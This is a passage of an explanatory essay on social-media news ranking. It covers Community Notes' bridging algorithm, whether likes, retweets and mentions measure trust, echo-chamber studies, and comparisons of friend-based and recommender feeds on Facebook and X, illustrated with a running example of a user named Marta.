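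Contributors may also help produce the agreement the system looks for. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), they weigh their private opinion against the penalties they expect for disagreeing. If Hana calls a note helpful because she expects others to, her rating no longer reflects her own opinion, which is what made it valuable. The paper proposes weighting raters by how consistent they are rather than by how often they side with the majority.

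The deeper problem is that agreement between left and right is only a proxy for accuracy. The online essay *Community Notes by X* also raises this objection. If the note about selfish drivers had instead given a correct accident figure that opponents of the closure refused to accept, it would still score 0.09. Bridging would have rejected many true statements in the past, and it will reject some now. It is better at picking items that are safe to show everyone than at judging the ones it leaves out. A ranking system can reduce this problem by using cross-group support as a bonus, as Bhadani and colleagues did, so that an article without it ranks somewhat lower but stays in the feed.

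### More than one kind of disagreement

X's models place every rater on a single line, which outside researchers have matched to the political left and right. To test whether one line is enough, Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and note a second viewpoint number. In their test on a more recent set of ratings, the second number reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6 per cent, and a third barely helped.

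They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news, because notes about Ukraine and COVID lie furthest out on it. There is better evidence that a second line exists than for what it means. Raters' positions, learned from eight other topics, predicted how they would judge notes on COVID and Ukraine but did not closely match the institutional-trust line.

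Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little division on the second line and 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. Adding the second line to the model would not by itself get the notes that divided people most on it published, because their helpfulness scores stayed low. The designers would have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either, which would be looser. Local disputes add further divides. If Marta's city is split between people who drive to work and people who don't, a note could win support from left-wing and right-wing cyclists but not from drivers.

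### From notes to feeds

Community Notes decides which notes appear under posts but does not change the order of the posts. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reports that in June 2025 X began a small trial that asked contributors to rate ordinary posts with some early likes. X wanted to develop an algorithm to find posts liked by people with different views. Social Media Today quotes X as saying that the ratings would not affect a post's reach, though they might later help to spotlight such posts.

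*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test in real feeds. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension showed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X either their normal feed or one of five alternatives. One alternative, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would value.

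Across all five alternatives combined, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Two of the five had a significant effect on polarisation individually, and Diverse Approval was not one of them. It was a fairly weak test of bridging because it used a model's predictions of approval instead of real ratings, which Community Notes uses, and with 1,433 people it could have missed a small effect.

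### Bridging among one person's contacts

A system could apply the same idea inside Marta's network by giving more weight to articles that dissimilar contacts both endorse. Suppose she also follows Gus, who drives to work and whose posts she never likes. Ben and Ema both shared 18 of the last 20 articles that either of them shared, an overlap of 0.9. Carla and Gus had 4 in common out of 20, an overlap of 0.2. If the system scores each pair of endorsers as 1 minus their overlap, an article from Ben and Ema gets 0.1 and one from Carla and Gus gets 0.8. The interaction signal would reverse that order, giving Ben and Ema's article 31 and Carla and Gus's 6, because Marta reacts to Ben so much. Combining the two scores would also restrain the feedback loop that keeps pushing Ben upwards.

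A low overlap may only mean that Gus shares football results. Community Notes can distinguish disagreement from lack of interest because its raters can mark a note "not helpful", while likes and retweets have no negative equivalent. A platform could instead estimate people's viewpoints from their behaviour across the whole site and apply the results to Marta's contacts, but X's viewpoint estimates cover only people who rate notes.

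The other difficulty is that Marta follows only five people, while even a note that 90 per cent of both sides find helpful needs about 36 ratings. Too few ratings can be a problem even for a whole language. Notes in Greek script get a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall, and X publishes 7.8 per cent of them, compared with 10.9 per cent overall. Andreou and Sirivianos calculate that the publication gap disappears when Greek notes get as many ratings as others. With five contacts, cross-group support could break ties or add a modest bonus, but it couldn't be a requirement for every article.

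Such support would at least be hard to fake, since an attacker would need Marta to follow several accounts that appear to disagree with each other. But the method depends on her following someone like Gus. If all her contacts support the closure, every pair of endorsers scores low, and the system would have to look for endorsements from opponents among people she doesn't follow.

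## Whether liking, retweeting and mentioning someone shows trust

Suppose Marta does follow Gus, the driver, and spends a month arguing with him about the road closure. She mentions him in twelve tweets and likes none of his. A score that adds up likes, retweets and mentions, as Polidoxa's does, would give Gus 12 points and Carla 6, although Marta believes what Carla writes about traffic and almost nothing Gus writes.

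Ranking news by interactions assumes that the number of times a user likes, retweets or mentions someone shows trust. Trusting someone about news means accepting what they report without checking it. Social networks have no button for recording this, so a system has to infer trust from things people do for other reasons.

### What each action can mean

| Action | What it can express | Could a trust score count it? |
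|---|---|---|
| Like | Agreement, amusement, sympathy, or a habit of liking whatever a friend posts | Yes, as weak evidence of fondness |
| Retweet | Agreement with the message, loyalty to a side, a wish to spread a joke or a warning | Yes, as evidence of agreement |
| Mention | Thanks, praise, a question, an accusation | Only if the system can tell these apart |
| Reply | Friendly chat, a correction, anger | Only if the system can tell these apart |
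| Private message | Closeness, dinner plans, a quarrel out of public view | Yes, as evidence of a real tie, if the user consents |

On Twitter a reply used to begin with the other person's name, so a count of mentions normally included replies. *Partisan Asymmetries in Online Political Activity* (2012) separates mentions at the start of a tweet from those in its body because they are different kinds of interaction. A tweet that begins with someone's name is usually addressed to them, while a mention in the body usually refers to them.

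The retweet is probably the best of the five for news, since it puts someone else's words in front of the user's own followers. But agreeing with a message is not the same as trusting its author. Marta already supported the closure when she retweeted Ben's post praising it, so her retweet is little evidence of whether she would believe him if he reported that the council had changed its mind.

### Retweets stayed within parties and mentions crossed them

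Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2011), in *Political Polarization on Twitter*, used about 250,000 tweets from the six weeks before the 2010 US midterm elections to build two networks, one linking users through retweets and the other through mentions, including replies. An algorithm that used only these links split the retweet network into two groups. Conover and colleagues then read the tweets of 1,000 users and labelled each user as left, right or undecidable. One retweet group was 93 per cent right-leaning and the other 80 per cent left-leaning. In the mention network, more than 97 per cent of users fell into a single group, which was 52 per cent right-leaning and 40 per cent left-leaning.

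They also compared the number of links between the labelled users with the number expected if everybody had picked people at random, regardless of politics. A ratio of 1 means politics made no difference:

| Links | Retweets | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Within the left | 1.70 | 1.23 |
| Within the right | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Between left and right | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.68 to 0.77 |

People hardly ever retweeted across the divide, but they mentioned the other side at about three-quarters of the random rate.

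Mentions between political opponents may not show trust. Conover and colleagues found that users often added the other side's hashtags to their tweets, so that nearly 30 per cent of the tweets under #p2, the main progressive hashtag, came from the right. They suggest that a progressive who saw one was unlikely to retweet it but might well reply to its author. Consistent with this, people who mixed both sides' hashtags sent and received more cross-party mentions. They also noticed that many of the tweets disparaged the other side, though they did not measure how many.

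The contrast between retweets and mentions is not always as sharp. *Characterizing and modeling an electoral campaign in the context of Twitter* (2013) measured how far Spanish politicians kept to their own party in 2011, on a scale where 0 means random mixing and 1 means no contact with other parties. Retweets scored 0.991 and mentions scored 0.905.

### How hostile cross-party replies are

In *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023), Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues measured the hostility that Conover and colleagues had only noticed. They took every public tweet from one day in September 2022 and examined politically active users in nine countries, including Poland, Turkey and the United States. They used software to estimate how likely a reader was to find a tweet toxic. In all nine countries, mentions of people on the other side were more toxic than mentions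 within a side. Politically engaged users rarely answered each other's mentions.

Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F*** You Biden*, give a sense of how large the difference is. They examined 2.4 million direct replies to political posts on X during the 2024 US election. The median toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

| | Replies from Democrats | Replies from Republicans |
|---|---|---|
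| To Democratic posts | 0.156 | 0.237 |
| To Republican posts | 0.263 | 0.164 |

Cross-party replies were more toxic than same-party replies to both Democratic and Republican posts, but the toxicity scores overlap heavily. Judging by the effect sizes, a random cross-party reply to either side's posts is more toxic than a random same-party reply to them only about 58 to 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Even that may be too high, because Singh and colleagues used a language model to guess each replier's party, and its instructions listed anger at Democrats as a sign of being Republican. An angry reply to a Democratic post was therefore more likely to be counted as cross-party.

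The number of these replies is a bigger problem for a trust score than their tone. Accounts labelled Republican wrote 66 per cent of the replies to Democratic posts. A system that counted replies as trust would score about 270,000 Republican accounts as trusting Democratic posters during an election campaign.

Some cross-party contact is friendly. Çetinkaya, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter*, found that about a third of the replies in their 2020 sample crossed US party lines. These replies were more toxic overall, but Democrats' tone changed more than Republicans' when they replied to the other side. Republicans' cross-party replies often went to small accounts and concerned personal matters. A system that ignored every mention of an opponent would discard personal conversations along with the insults.

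### What happens when a score adds them together

The example of Marta and Gus shows the dilemma this creates. Here are her interactions over the month, with her 30 for Ben and 6 for Carla broken down by type:

| | Likes | Retweets | Mentions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 14 | 10 | 6 | 30 |
| Gus | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Carla | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

If the system counts only retweets, Ben comes first, Carla second and Gus last. This ranking fairly reflects whom Marta agrees with, so it gives her a narrow feed. If it counts only mentions, Gus comes first and Marta sees the drivers' objections, but only because he annoys her. The total mixes agreement with attention, so you can't tell which one Gus's 12 reflects.

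Showing Marta Gus's posts could still be useful, because her other contacts never pass on the drivers' side and she might learn something from it. But a system that shows them for this reason should count interactions separately from trust. It could then give a few places in her feed to people she argues with, without treating what they say as reliable.

Sorting mentions by tone would help only a little. If Marta writes to Gus that the minutes give a six-month trial, toxicity software would not flag her tweet, though it shows she doesn't believe him. She may send Ben ruder messages simply because they are old friends. Singh and colleagues also warn that the software they used may miss irony and coded language.

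### Friends' names make articles more interesting

Interactions don't have to be a perfect record of trust to be useful. If friends' endorsements helped people find good articles, a rough score might be good enough. Kulkarni and Chi (2013), in *All the News that's Fit to Read*, tested this on 59 Google employees in non-technical jobs. Each saw 24 headlines on four pages. Two pages showed articles that the person's contacts had publicly endorsed on Google+, the company's social network at the time, and the other two showed articles from Google News. On one page of each kind, a name appeared beside every article. Participants clicked on whatever interested them and rated it from 1 to 5:

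| Articles | Average rating without a name | Average rating with a name |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by the reader's contacts | 3.11 | 3.61 (the contact's name) |
| From Google News | 3.17 | 2.79 (a stranger's name) |

With the names hidden, the articles that contacts had endorsed did no better than Google's general selection. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for random links on Twitter. Showing the contacts' names made the articles more interesting. Readers also clicked slightly more articles per page when the names were shown (2.16, compared with 1.98), but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

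Kulkarni and Chi interviewed eight of the participants afterwards. People often remembered that a friend had endorsed an article but not which friend, unless it was a close one. One participant would read most things that a particular friend recommended. Three clicked on something because the friend who endorsed it was an expert, such as a cartoonist who had endorsed a cartoon. Kulkarni and Chi conclude that a friend's name is persuasive once the friend is close enough or expert enough, and that beyond this point it matters little who the friend is. Eight interviews are little evidence, but if this conclusion is right, a trust score from 0 to 99 is more fine-grained than the distinctions readers make.

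Anonymous endorsements also change what people read. Messing and Westwood (2012), in *Selective Exposure in the Age of Social Media*, asked 739 Americans to choose one of four stories in each of four categories. They randomly assigned news outlets' names to the stories, and gave one story in each set more than 10,000 recommendations and the others fewer than 1,000. When participants saw only the outlets' names, Republicans chose the story labelled Fox News 38 per cent of the time. When they also saw recommendation counts, the figure fell to 25 per cent, the same as random choice would give. Among Democrats, the share choosing MSNBC fell from 30 to 27 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

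Messing and Westwood say they did not study recommendations from friends, and the counts in their experiment were totals from unnamed people. The experiment is therefore better evidence about popularity ranking than about whether social recommendations free people from partisan habits. Like D'Ignazi and colleagues, they assigned the counts at random, and people followed the counts anyway.

### What people share can help to rate publishers

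One use of interactions does bear on accuracy. Pratelli, Saracco and Petrocchi (2025), in *TROPIC*, describe a tool, based on a method they published in 2024, that estimates the reliability of news publishers nobody has rated yet. It starts from experts' scores out of 100 for some publishers. The tool scores each person who shares widely circulated news by averaging the scores of the publishers they share. It then scores an unrated publisher by averaging the scores of the people who share its articles.

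Suppose Carla shares three articles from a publisher rated 90 and one from a publisher rated 50. If each article counts equally, her score is 80. Dev's score is 70, and a member of the drivers' group has a score of 30. If all three share a new local news site, the site gets their average score, 60. If only Carla and Dev share it, it gets 75.

The method assumes that people who share unreliable publishers tend to share other unreliable ones. Pratelli and colleagues report a good balance between accuracy and cost, though their description of the tool gives no figures. The method starts from experts' ratings of publishers and doesn't use how often people like each other's posts. Polidoxa could have used something similar to score Marta's contacts by the quality of what they share instead of by how often she likes their posts. It would then have depended somewhat on the people who rate the publishers,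 which its designers wanted to avoid.

### Close-knit retweeters can share poor sources

*Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers* (2023), an earlier study by the same team, shows how poorly retweets can measure trust. Pratelli, Saracco and Petrocchi examined 1.87 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccination from September 2021, written by about 136,000 users. They count a group as an echo chamber if its members meet three conditions. Members must belong to the same political community, which the researchers infer from whom people retweet. They must share the same news links far more often than chance would explain, given how active they are and how popular the links are. They must also be connected by a chain of retweets. This definition is looser than Nguyen's because it doesn't require distrust of outsiders.

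Only 473 users qualified, about 0.35 per cent of the total, and all belonged to the community around two right-wing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Lega. Pratelli and colleagues used NewsGuard's ratings to check where their links led:

| Chance that a shared link leads to | Inside the echo chambers | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| An untrustworthy source | 0.377 | 0.129 |
| A trustworthy source | 0.232 | 0.379 |

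The remaining links led to unrated sites and other kinds of page. Members also retweeted one another in close-knit groups. If a member was connected by retweets to two people, those two were connected to each other 56 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent in the rest of the community. A ranking system that treated interactions as trust would rate trust among members as high and fill their feeds with one another's links, almost four in ten of which led to untrustworthy sources. Though few, the members produced about a third of their community's retweets, so a system that learned from retweets would get much of its data from them.

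This doesn't show that retweeting each other made people share worse sources. Many members opposed vaccination and would probably have shared similar links without the others' encouragement. The study covers one heated debate in one country, and its test for shared links is strict, which partly explains why it found so few chambers. Pratelli and colleagues also point out that echo chambers don't have to rely on poor sources. A group of epidemiologists who retweet one another and share the same journal articles could meet all three conditions. Retweet counts would look the same in both groups, so a reader couldn't use them to decide which group to believe.

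### People act differently when others are watching

Most of the actions in a trust score are public, or were when Polidoxa's designers chose them, so they may partly reflect how a person wants to look to others. Moehring and Molina (2023), in *Social Influence and News Consumption*, ran a field experiment on this with 3,757 American Twitter users. Each participant received a summary of the political leaning of the news outlets they followed. Some could then enter a lottery by tweeting that summary to their followers, while the others could enter by tweeting a message that revealed nothing. Everyone could change which outlets they followed before the tweet went out.

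People who might have to publish their summary were 21 per cent more likely than the others to change at least one outlet and 41 per cent more likely to move towards the political centre, and these differences lasted for months. They were also less than a third as likely to send the tweet, which suggests that many preferred to keep their news habits private. Those who had followed no news outlets tended to move towards their contacts' politics instead, though usually by much less.

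Having an audience made most people's choices more balanced, which is good news for anyone worried about echo chambers but a problem for a trust score. If Marta follows the city newspaper because her colleagues might look at her profile, but never opens the paper, a system would still record that she trusts it.

Kulkarni and Chi saw a hint of the same effect in a separate online experiment. People who saw recommendations from an invented company clicked on an average of 7.3 headlines, compared with 6.2 if they had learned that others would see what they read. Kulkarni and Chi found no significant effect of this kind among the Google staff.

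Moehring and Molina also told some participants the average political leaning of the news their contacts followed. These participants corrected their beliefs about their contacts but did not change their own outlets. This suggests that people rely on their contacts' judgement less than Polidoxa's motto recommends, although an average leaning is a vague guide to choosing outlets, and someone who ignores it might still read an article that a friend recommends.

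### Asking people whom they trust

A system could avoid most of these problems by asking users whom they trust. Polidoxa's prototype did this through the static trust value, but its designers expected recorded behaviour to correct the answers. Trustnet, the extension described in Jahanbakhsh and Karger's *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (2024), relies on the answers alone. Its users name the people whose judgement of accuracy they trust. This list is separate from the list of people they follow, and it is private, so users can't use it to impress others.

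The extension lets any user mark a web page as accurate or inaccurate and give a reason. When someone else opens the page, a panel shows the verdicts of the people they trust, or of those they follow if nobody they trust has judged it. The panel is green if all of them call the page accurate, red if all call it inaccurate, and orange if they disagree. The extension also fades links to pages that people they trust consider inaccurate. Marta could name Carla as someone she trusts and leave out Ben, and she could argue with Gus every day without moving him up. She could also name a quiet friend whose posts she reads but never likes.

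Jahanbakhsh and Karger tried the extension on 32 people for two weeks, asking each to judge two items a day. Participants submitted 641 assessments and 39 questions about accuracy. Their most common reasons concerned whether an article separated fact from opinion (116 times) and whether its sources were credible (93 times). They were lukewarm about the tool. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how useful it would be if many people adopted it at 2.57, and seeing assessments on the page itself at 2.84. Nine worried that assessors might be biased or abusive, and eight thought the tool took too much time.

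The trial could not test trust between friends because the researchers failed to recruit any of the acquaintances they had asked participants to suggest. Instead, they set everyone to follow everyone else at the start. Most participants were therefore judging articles for strangers, which may explain some of the worry about bias.

The most useful result for interaction-based ranking comes from a follow-up survey of 25 participants, which asked whose assessments they would want on each subject. They could name several groups:

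| Subject | Professionals and experts | Academics | Journalists | Other users | Friends and family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 11 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Health | 17 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Foreign affairs | 6 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Sport | 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

No more than two people mentioned friends and family on any subject. But an interaction signal mostly picks out friends and family, because many users chat with them. The groups can overlap, as with the cartoonist, and people may make their habits sound more sensible than they are. But the answers changed with the subject, which supports Polidoxa's unimplemented plan for separate scores by topic.

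Asking users to state whom they trust takes effort, and the lists stay short. If Marta names four people, most of the articles she opens will have no verdict from any of them. Jahanbakhsh and Karger suggest extending trust to the people her trusted contacts trust, or training an AI system to predict how those contacts would judge an article, but both would bring back guesswork. A simpler compromise would use retweets only to suggest names. After Marta had shared several of Carla's posts about traffic, the system could ask whether she trusts Carla on that subject, and not count the retweets as trust until she answered.

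Asking users whom they trust does nothing to prevent echo chambers, as Jahanbakhsh and Karger acknowledge. They argue that people have a right to choose whose judgement they hear, and they designed the extension to show users up to ten widely trusted people who have assessed a page and whom they don't yet follow or trust. The trial was too small to show whether users would listen to these assessors. A member of the drivers' group would presumably name its organiser and leave out the city newspaper. The system would then have an accurate record of whom he trusts, but he would still see only the group's opinion of the newspaper.

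## Whether friends narrow the news more than recommendation algorithms do

Sceptics of the echo-chamber worry reply that few people have contacts as uniform as the drivers' group. Most people's contacts include cousins, old classmates and colleagues whom they did not choose for their politics, and who share articles the user would never have looked for. The sceptics say that people who still read only one side do so mainly because they skip what they disagree with, which they would do under any ranking rule.

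Facebook's researchers supplied much of the evidence for this view. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015) cites the company's earlier finding that much of what people see and share comes from weak ties, meaning friends they interact with less often, who are more likely than close friends to differ from them. It also cites Messing and Westwood's experiment, in which recommendation counts weakened people's preference for partisan outlets.

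The argument from weak ties supports some network-based rankings better than others. A feed that shows all contacts' posts in chronological order, or counts their endorsements equally, gives weak ties the same chance as strong ones. Ranking by interaction puts weak ties last, because they are by definition people the user rarely interacts with through likes, retweets or mentions. So if the sceptics are right that varied news comes from weak ties, a system like Polidoxa's would push down the contacts who supply it.

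### From friends' shares to clicks

Bakshy and colleagues measured how much news from the other political side remains at each step between a friend's post and a click. They studied 10.1 million Americans who stated their politics on their Facebook profiles, over six months from July 2014. Software identified about 226,000 "hard news" articles, on politics, world affairs or the economy. Each article's score was the average politics of the people who shared it, from −2 for very liberal to 2 for very conservative. An article shared by three liberals, a moderate and a conservative scored −0.4. The score doesn't measure the slant of the article itself.

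| Share of hard news from the other side | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If articles came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Seen in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

Facebook's ranking removed about one percentage point for each group. Users' own clicks removed two points for liberals and four for conservatives. Users' choice of friends removed 22 points for liberals and six for conservatives, in both cases more than ranking and clicks combined.

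This is good evidence for the sceptics' claim that the algorithm did little, but it goes against their claim that friends keep the news mixed. For liberals, nearly nine-tenths of the narrowing happened before the ranking began. A system that relied on friends alone would have kept that narrowing and removed only the smallest part, which the ranking added.

The evidence that personal choice matters more than ranking is also weaker than it looks. Bakshy and colleagues calculated that, among articles friends had shared, the ranking made conservatives 5 per cent less likely to see an opposing article than an agreeing one. Conservatives were also 17 per cent less likely to click on an opposing article once they saw it. For liberals the figures were 8 per cent and 6 per cent, so by this measure the ranking narrowed their news slightly more than their own choices did.

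On average, 23 per cent of people's friends were on the opposing side, but a quarter of users had fewer than 9 per cent and another quarter had more than 33 per cent. These figures must count only friends who had stated their politics on their profile, since just 9 per cent of American users did so. Those users may choose friends and articles differently from the other 91 per cent, and the study can't show whether they do.

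All three researchers worked with Facebook, which had an interest in the result. According to Science News' *On Facebook, you control the slant of the news you choose* (2015), the political scientist David Lazer wanted outside researchers to examine the site too, and expected new privacy rules to make that harder. He also warned that the ranking's small effect might grow. In April 2015, a few weeks before the study appeared, Facebook had announced a new formula for identifying the friends each user cares about most. Lazer argued that links to opposing views will become rarer if those friends share the user's politics. His warning applies to any ranking based on users' interactions, and the study's one-point figure predates both this change and the larger one of 2018.

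### Counting by website and counting by story

Lazer later helped lead the outside study he had asked for, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023). It used aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election, so it did not depend on the minority who state their politics. Segregation between liberals and conservatives was high in the political news people could have seen, higher in what the feed showed them, and higher still in what they engaged with. Only conservatives read a large segment of the news, which included most of the articles that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false. There was no liberal equivalent.

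Messing, one of the three researchers behind the 2015 study, disputed the claim about the feed in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023). He points out that segregation grew after ranking only when the researchers counted audiences by website, and that ranking made no difference on average when they counted by individual story.

The measure runs from 0, when liberals and conservatives read all the same things, to 1, when they have no reading in common. Suppose the city newspaper publishes one column praising the road closure and another attacking it. A hundred supporters share the first and a hundred opponents share the second. Segregation is 0 when measured by website, because both groups share the same newspaper equally, but 1 when measured by story, because they share different columns.

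Measuring segregation by website can also produce a false increase. Suppose the feed starts showing supporters a praising column from the cycling blog instead of the newspaper's, and opponents an attacking column from the drivers' site instead of the newspaper's. Segregation by website rises from 0 to 1, although every reader still sees one column that agrees with them. Messing suspects that something similar happened on Facebook, where links to sites that host all kinds of views, such as YouTube and Reddit, may have ranked lower than other links.

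*Curation Bubbles* explains that people's networks pick out individual stories from a source, so a measure based on whole sources misses much of the sorting in a feed built from friends. If Ben shares only a balanced newspaper's articles in favour of cycling, Marta's feed has only one side of the issue, but that measure would still count the newspaper as balanced.

Messing's correction removes the evidence against the feed's ranking, but it also weakens the sceptics' argument about personal choice. González-Bailón and colleagues note that the gap between what people could have seen and what they engaged with appears only when news is counted by website. Neither the ranking nor users' reactions therefore added much segregation when news is counted by story. Segregation by story was very high, much higher than the website count suggested, but it was already present in what users' friends, pages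 and groups had posted.

Messing is defending his own earlier work, and he worked at Facebook until January 2020, but he reports details that don't help his case. Ranking slightly increased segregation for stories shared by users and pages but decreased it in groups, so the overall average was zero. He also accepts that his 2015 study ignored Facebook's friend suggestions. If the company suggested Ema to Marta because they both knew Ben, some of the narrowing that the study attributed to Marta's choice of friends came from an algorithm.

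The same research project also ran a randomised trial that gave some users a feed ordered by time. As Messing reads the results, Facebook's usual ranking showed people more from both like-minded and opposing sources than the time-ordered feed did, and less from sources in between. Among political posts alone, it showed less from like-minded sources. This may be partly because Facebook was ranking political posts lower in general, as reports suggest it did around that time.

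### What retweets added on Twitter

Friends look better in a comparison with the news people pick for themselves. Researchers who traced articles from major American news outlets across Twitter in 2009 compared the two directly. They looked at about 419,000 active users who followed at least two outlets. Of these, 91 per cent followed outlets on only one political side. When the researchers also counted the articles that reached people through other users they followed, the share who received only one side fell to 41 per cent. (Their introduction gives 41 per cent as the share who did receive both sides, but their detailed results fit the first reading.)

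This doesn't contradict the Facebook figures, because the two studies use different baselines. Friends gave people a narrower range of news than random strangers would have, but a wider range than people chose for themselves. Marta would probably never subscribe to a newsletter for drivers, but a cousin might send her an article from it.

The researchers estimated that when people retweeted a political article from the other side, it was more likely to have come from someone who followed them back. This is the best evidence for ranking by personal ties, because it suggests that people will pass on an unwelcome article if an acquaintance shared it.

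The result is weaker than the drop from 91 to 41 per cent suggests. A single article from the other side was enough to move a person out of the one-sided group. Most of the outlets leaned left, and when the researchers balanced the two sides, the share of non-followers who saw each side's outlets through retweets fell from a little over half to a little under half. Of the people who followed outlets on only one side, 86 per cent never retweeted an article from the other. The researchers also did not examine the comments people added, so some articles from the other side may have come with scornful comments, which could confirm the distrust of outsiders felt by someone already in an echo chamber.

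### Social media against search and email

Friends can also be compared with the other routes by which people reach websites. Nikolov and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring online social bubbles*, object that the random baseline in the Facebook study represents a world without bias, which may not exist. They compared the sites people reached from search engines, email and social media, using 106 million clicks made on Indiana University's network between 2006 and 2010.

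The researchers measured variety by entropy, which is high when clicks are spread evenly over many sites and low when a few sites get most of them. In two samples of 50 clicks that they present as typical, search had an entropy of 5.4 and social media 4.2, equivalent to spreading clicks evenly over about 42 and about 18 sites. Social media was significantly narrower than search across the whole period, for news as well as for everything else. The data can't show whether friends or the platforms' ranking caused this.

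In *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure*, Nikolov, Lalmas and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison with 2.4 billion clicks by 10.5 million users of a Yahoo browser toolbar in 2014 and 2015. They separated two biases that the first study had mixed together. Homogeneity bias means a person's clicks go to few sites, whichever those are. Popularity bias means the clicks go to sites with a high PageRank, a score based on links from other sites.

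Homogeneity bias is 1 minus the ratio of the clicks' entropy to its highest possible value. If there were only three sites and Marta's ten clicks were split 8, 1 and 1 among them, her bias would be 0.42. With a split of 4, 3 and 3, it would be 0.01. A network-based feed could score high on homogeneity and low on popularity, for example if Marta read only one obscure cycling blog. A popularity ranking tends to score high on both.

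Across all websites, email had the most homogeneity bias and popularity bias, search engines had the least, and social media was in between. Facebook was among the less biased social networks. For news sites alone, popularity bias was higher on every platform and the differences between platforms almost disappeared, except that Google News and Reddit had lower homogeneity bias. Neither depends on a user's friends, since Google News selects stories automatically and Reddit ranks posts by the votes of strangers.

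This suggests that social media was not much narrower than other routes to news by 2015, although the broadest routes did not involve friends. But the comparison counts sites and ignores what they publish. Someone who divides their reading equally among ten cycling blogs gets a lower bias score than someone who reads only the city newspaper, even if the newspaper covers every side of the closure and the blogs cover only one. *Curation Bubbles* gives another reason for caution, because two people who click on the same site may be reading opposite things.

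### Followed accounts against recommended posts on X

X offers the most direct test because its users can switch between two feeds. The Following feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, while the recommender model orders the For You feed.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, tested both feeds on 243 American users in late 2023. A browser extension recorded the tweets participants saw during a week of normal use. In the second week, it let each person see only one feed, chosen at random, and in the third week only the other.

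Wang and colleagues found that Following showed more one-sided and more extreme news sources than For You, the opposite of what they had predicted. To measure one-sidedness, they multiplied each user's politics, from −3 to 3, by a rating of the news site's bias, from −42 to 42. An extremely liberal user (−3) who sees a link to the New York Times (−8.13) gets a score of 24.39. Scores were on average 2.8 points higher on Following, and the sources were 1.2 points more extreme. The sources on For You were not significantly more reliable, though Wang and colleagues call them slightly more reliable in the paper's summary.

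For You also contained much less news. Only 0.94 per cent of the tweets that people saw in that condition linked to a news site, compared with 3.26 per cent in the other. The figures from the first week, when people used X as usual, show why this matters:

| | Following | For You |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with a news link | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| News links from the other side, left-leaning users | 1.5% | 2.7% |
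| News links from the other side, right-leaning users | 13.5% | 11.8% |
| Links from the other side per 1,000 tweets, left-leaning users | about 1.1 | about 0.4 |
| Links from the other side per 1,000 tweets, right-leaning users | about 10 | about 2 |

The last two rows are rough because they multiply averages across users. Among left-leaning users, news from the other side made up a larger share of the news in For You, but Following still had more than twice as many links to it. For You would therefore suit someone concerned about the balance of a feed, while Following would suit someone concerned that a reader will miss an important article. An epistemic bubble depends on whether relevant views are missing, so the number of links matters at least as much as the share.

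News links are also a small part of the politics on X, and audits of whole posts find more fault with the recommender. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the first ten tweets from each feed for 806 users in February 2023. The users judged the recommended tweets to be more partisan and more hostile to their political opponents, by about a quarter of a standard deviation each. Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets that users said they most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry, but more of them may have agreed with the user. Asking people what they want to see, as Trustnet asks them whom they trust, could therefore make a feed both calmer and narrower.

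Researchers can vary whom an automated account follows, which they can't do with real users. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) ran 18 such accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections for *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*. Each account began by following one Senate candidate and added up to 12 accounts a day. The researchers scored the tweet authors in each account's newest-first and recommended feeds from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The average author was 1.54 points further right for accounts with right-leaning networks than for those with left-leaning ones. Switching from the newest-first feed to the recommended one moved the average by 0.12 points.

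An account's contacts largely determined which side it heard from, even when the algorithm chose the posts. But the figure of about thirteen times exaggerates the network's effect relative to the algorithm's, because it compares the difference between two opposite kinds of network with the difference between two versions of the same account's feed.

The algorithm moved all the accounts to the right, so its effect depended on where they started. It brought accounts with left-leaning networks closer to the middle and pushed those with right-leaning networks further out. It also doubled how often the right-leaning accounts encountered false or unsupported rumours about the election, from 14 to 28 per cent of sessions. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes the same imbalance on X more recently. Compared with the Following feed,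 the For You feed showed left-leaning users over 22 per cent more right-leaning content and right-leaning users 17 per cent less left-leaning content. Judged by variety alone, the recommender widened the news that left-leaning users saw and narrowed it for right-leaning users.

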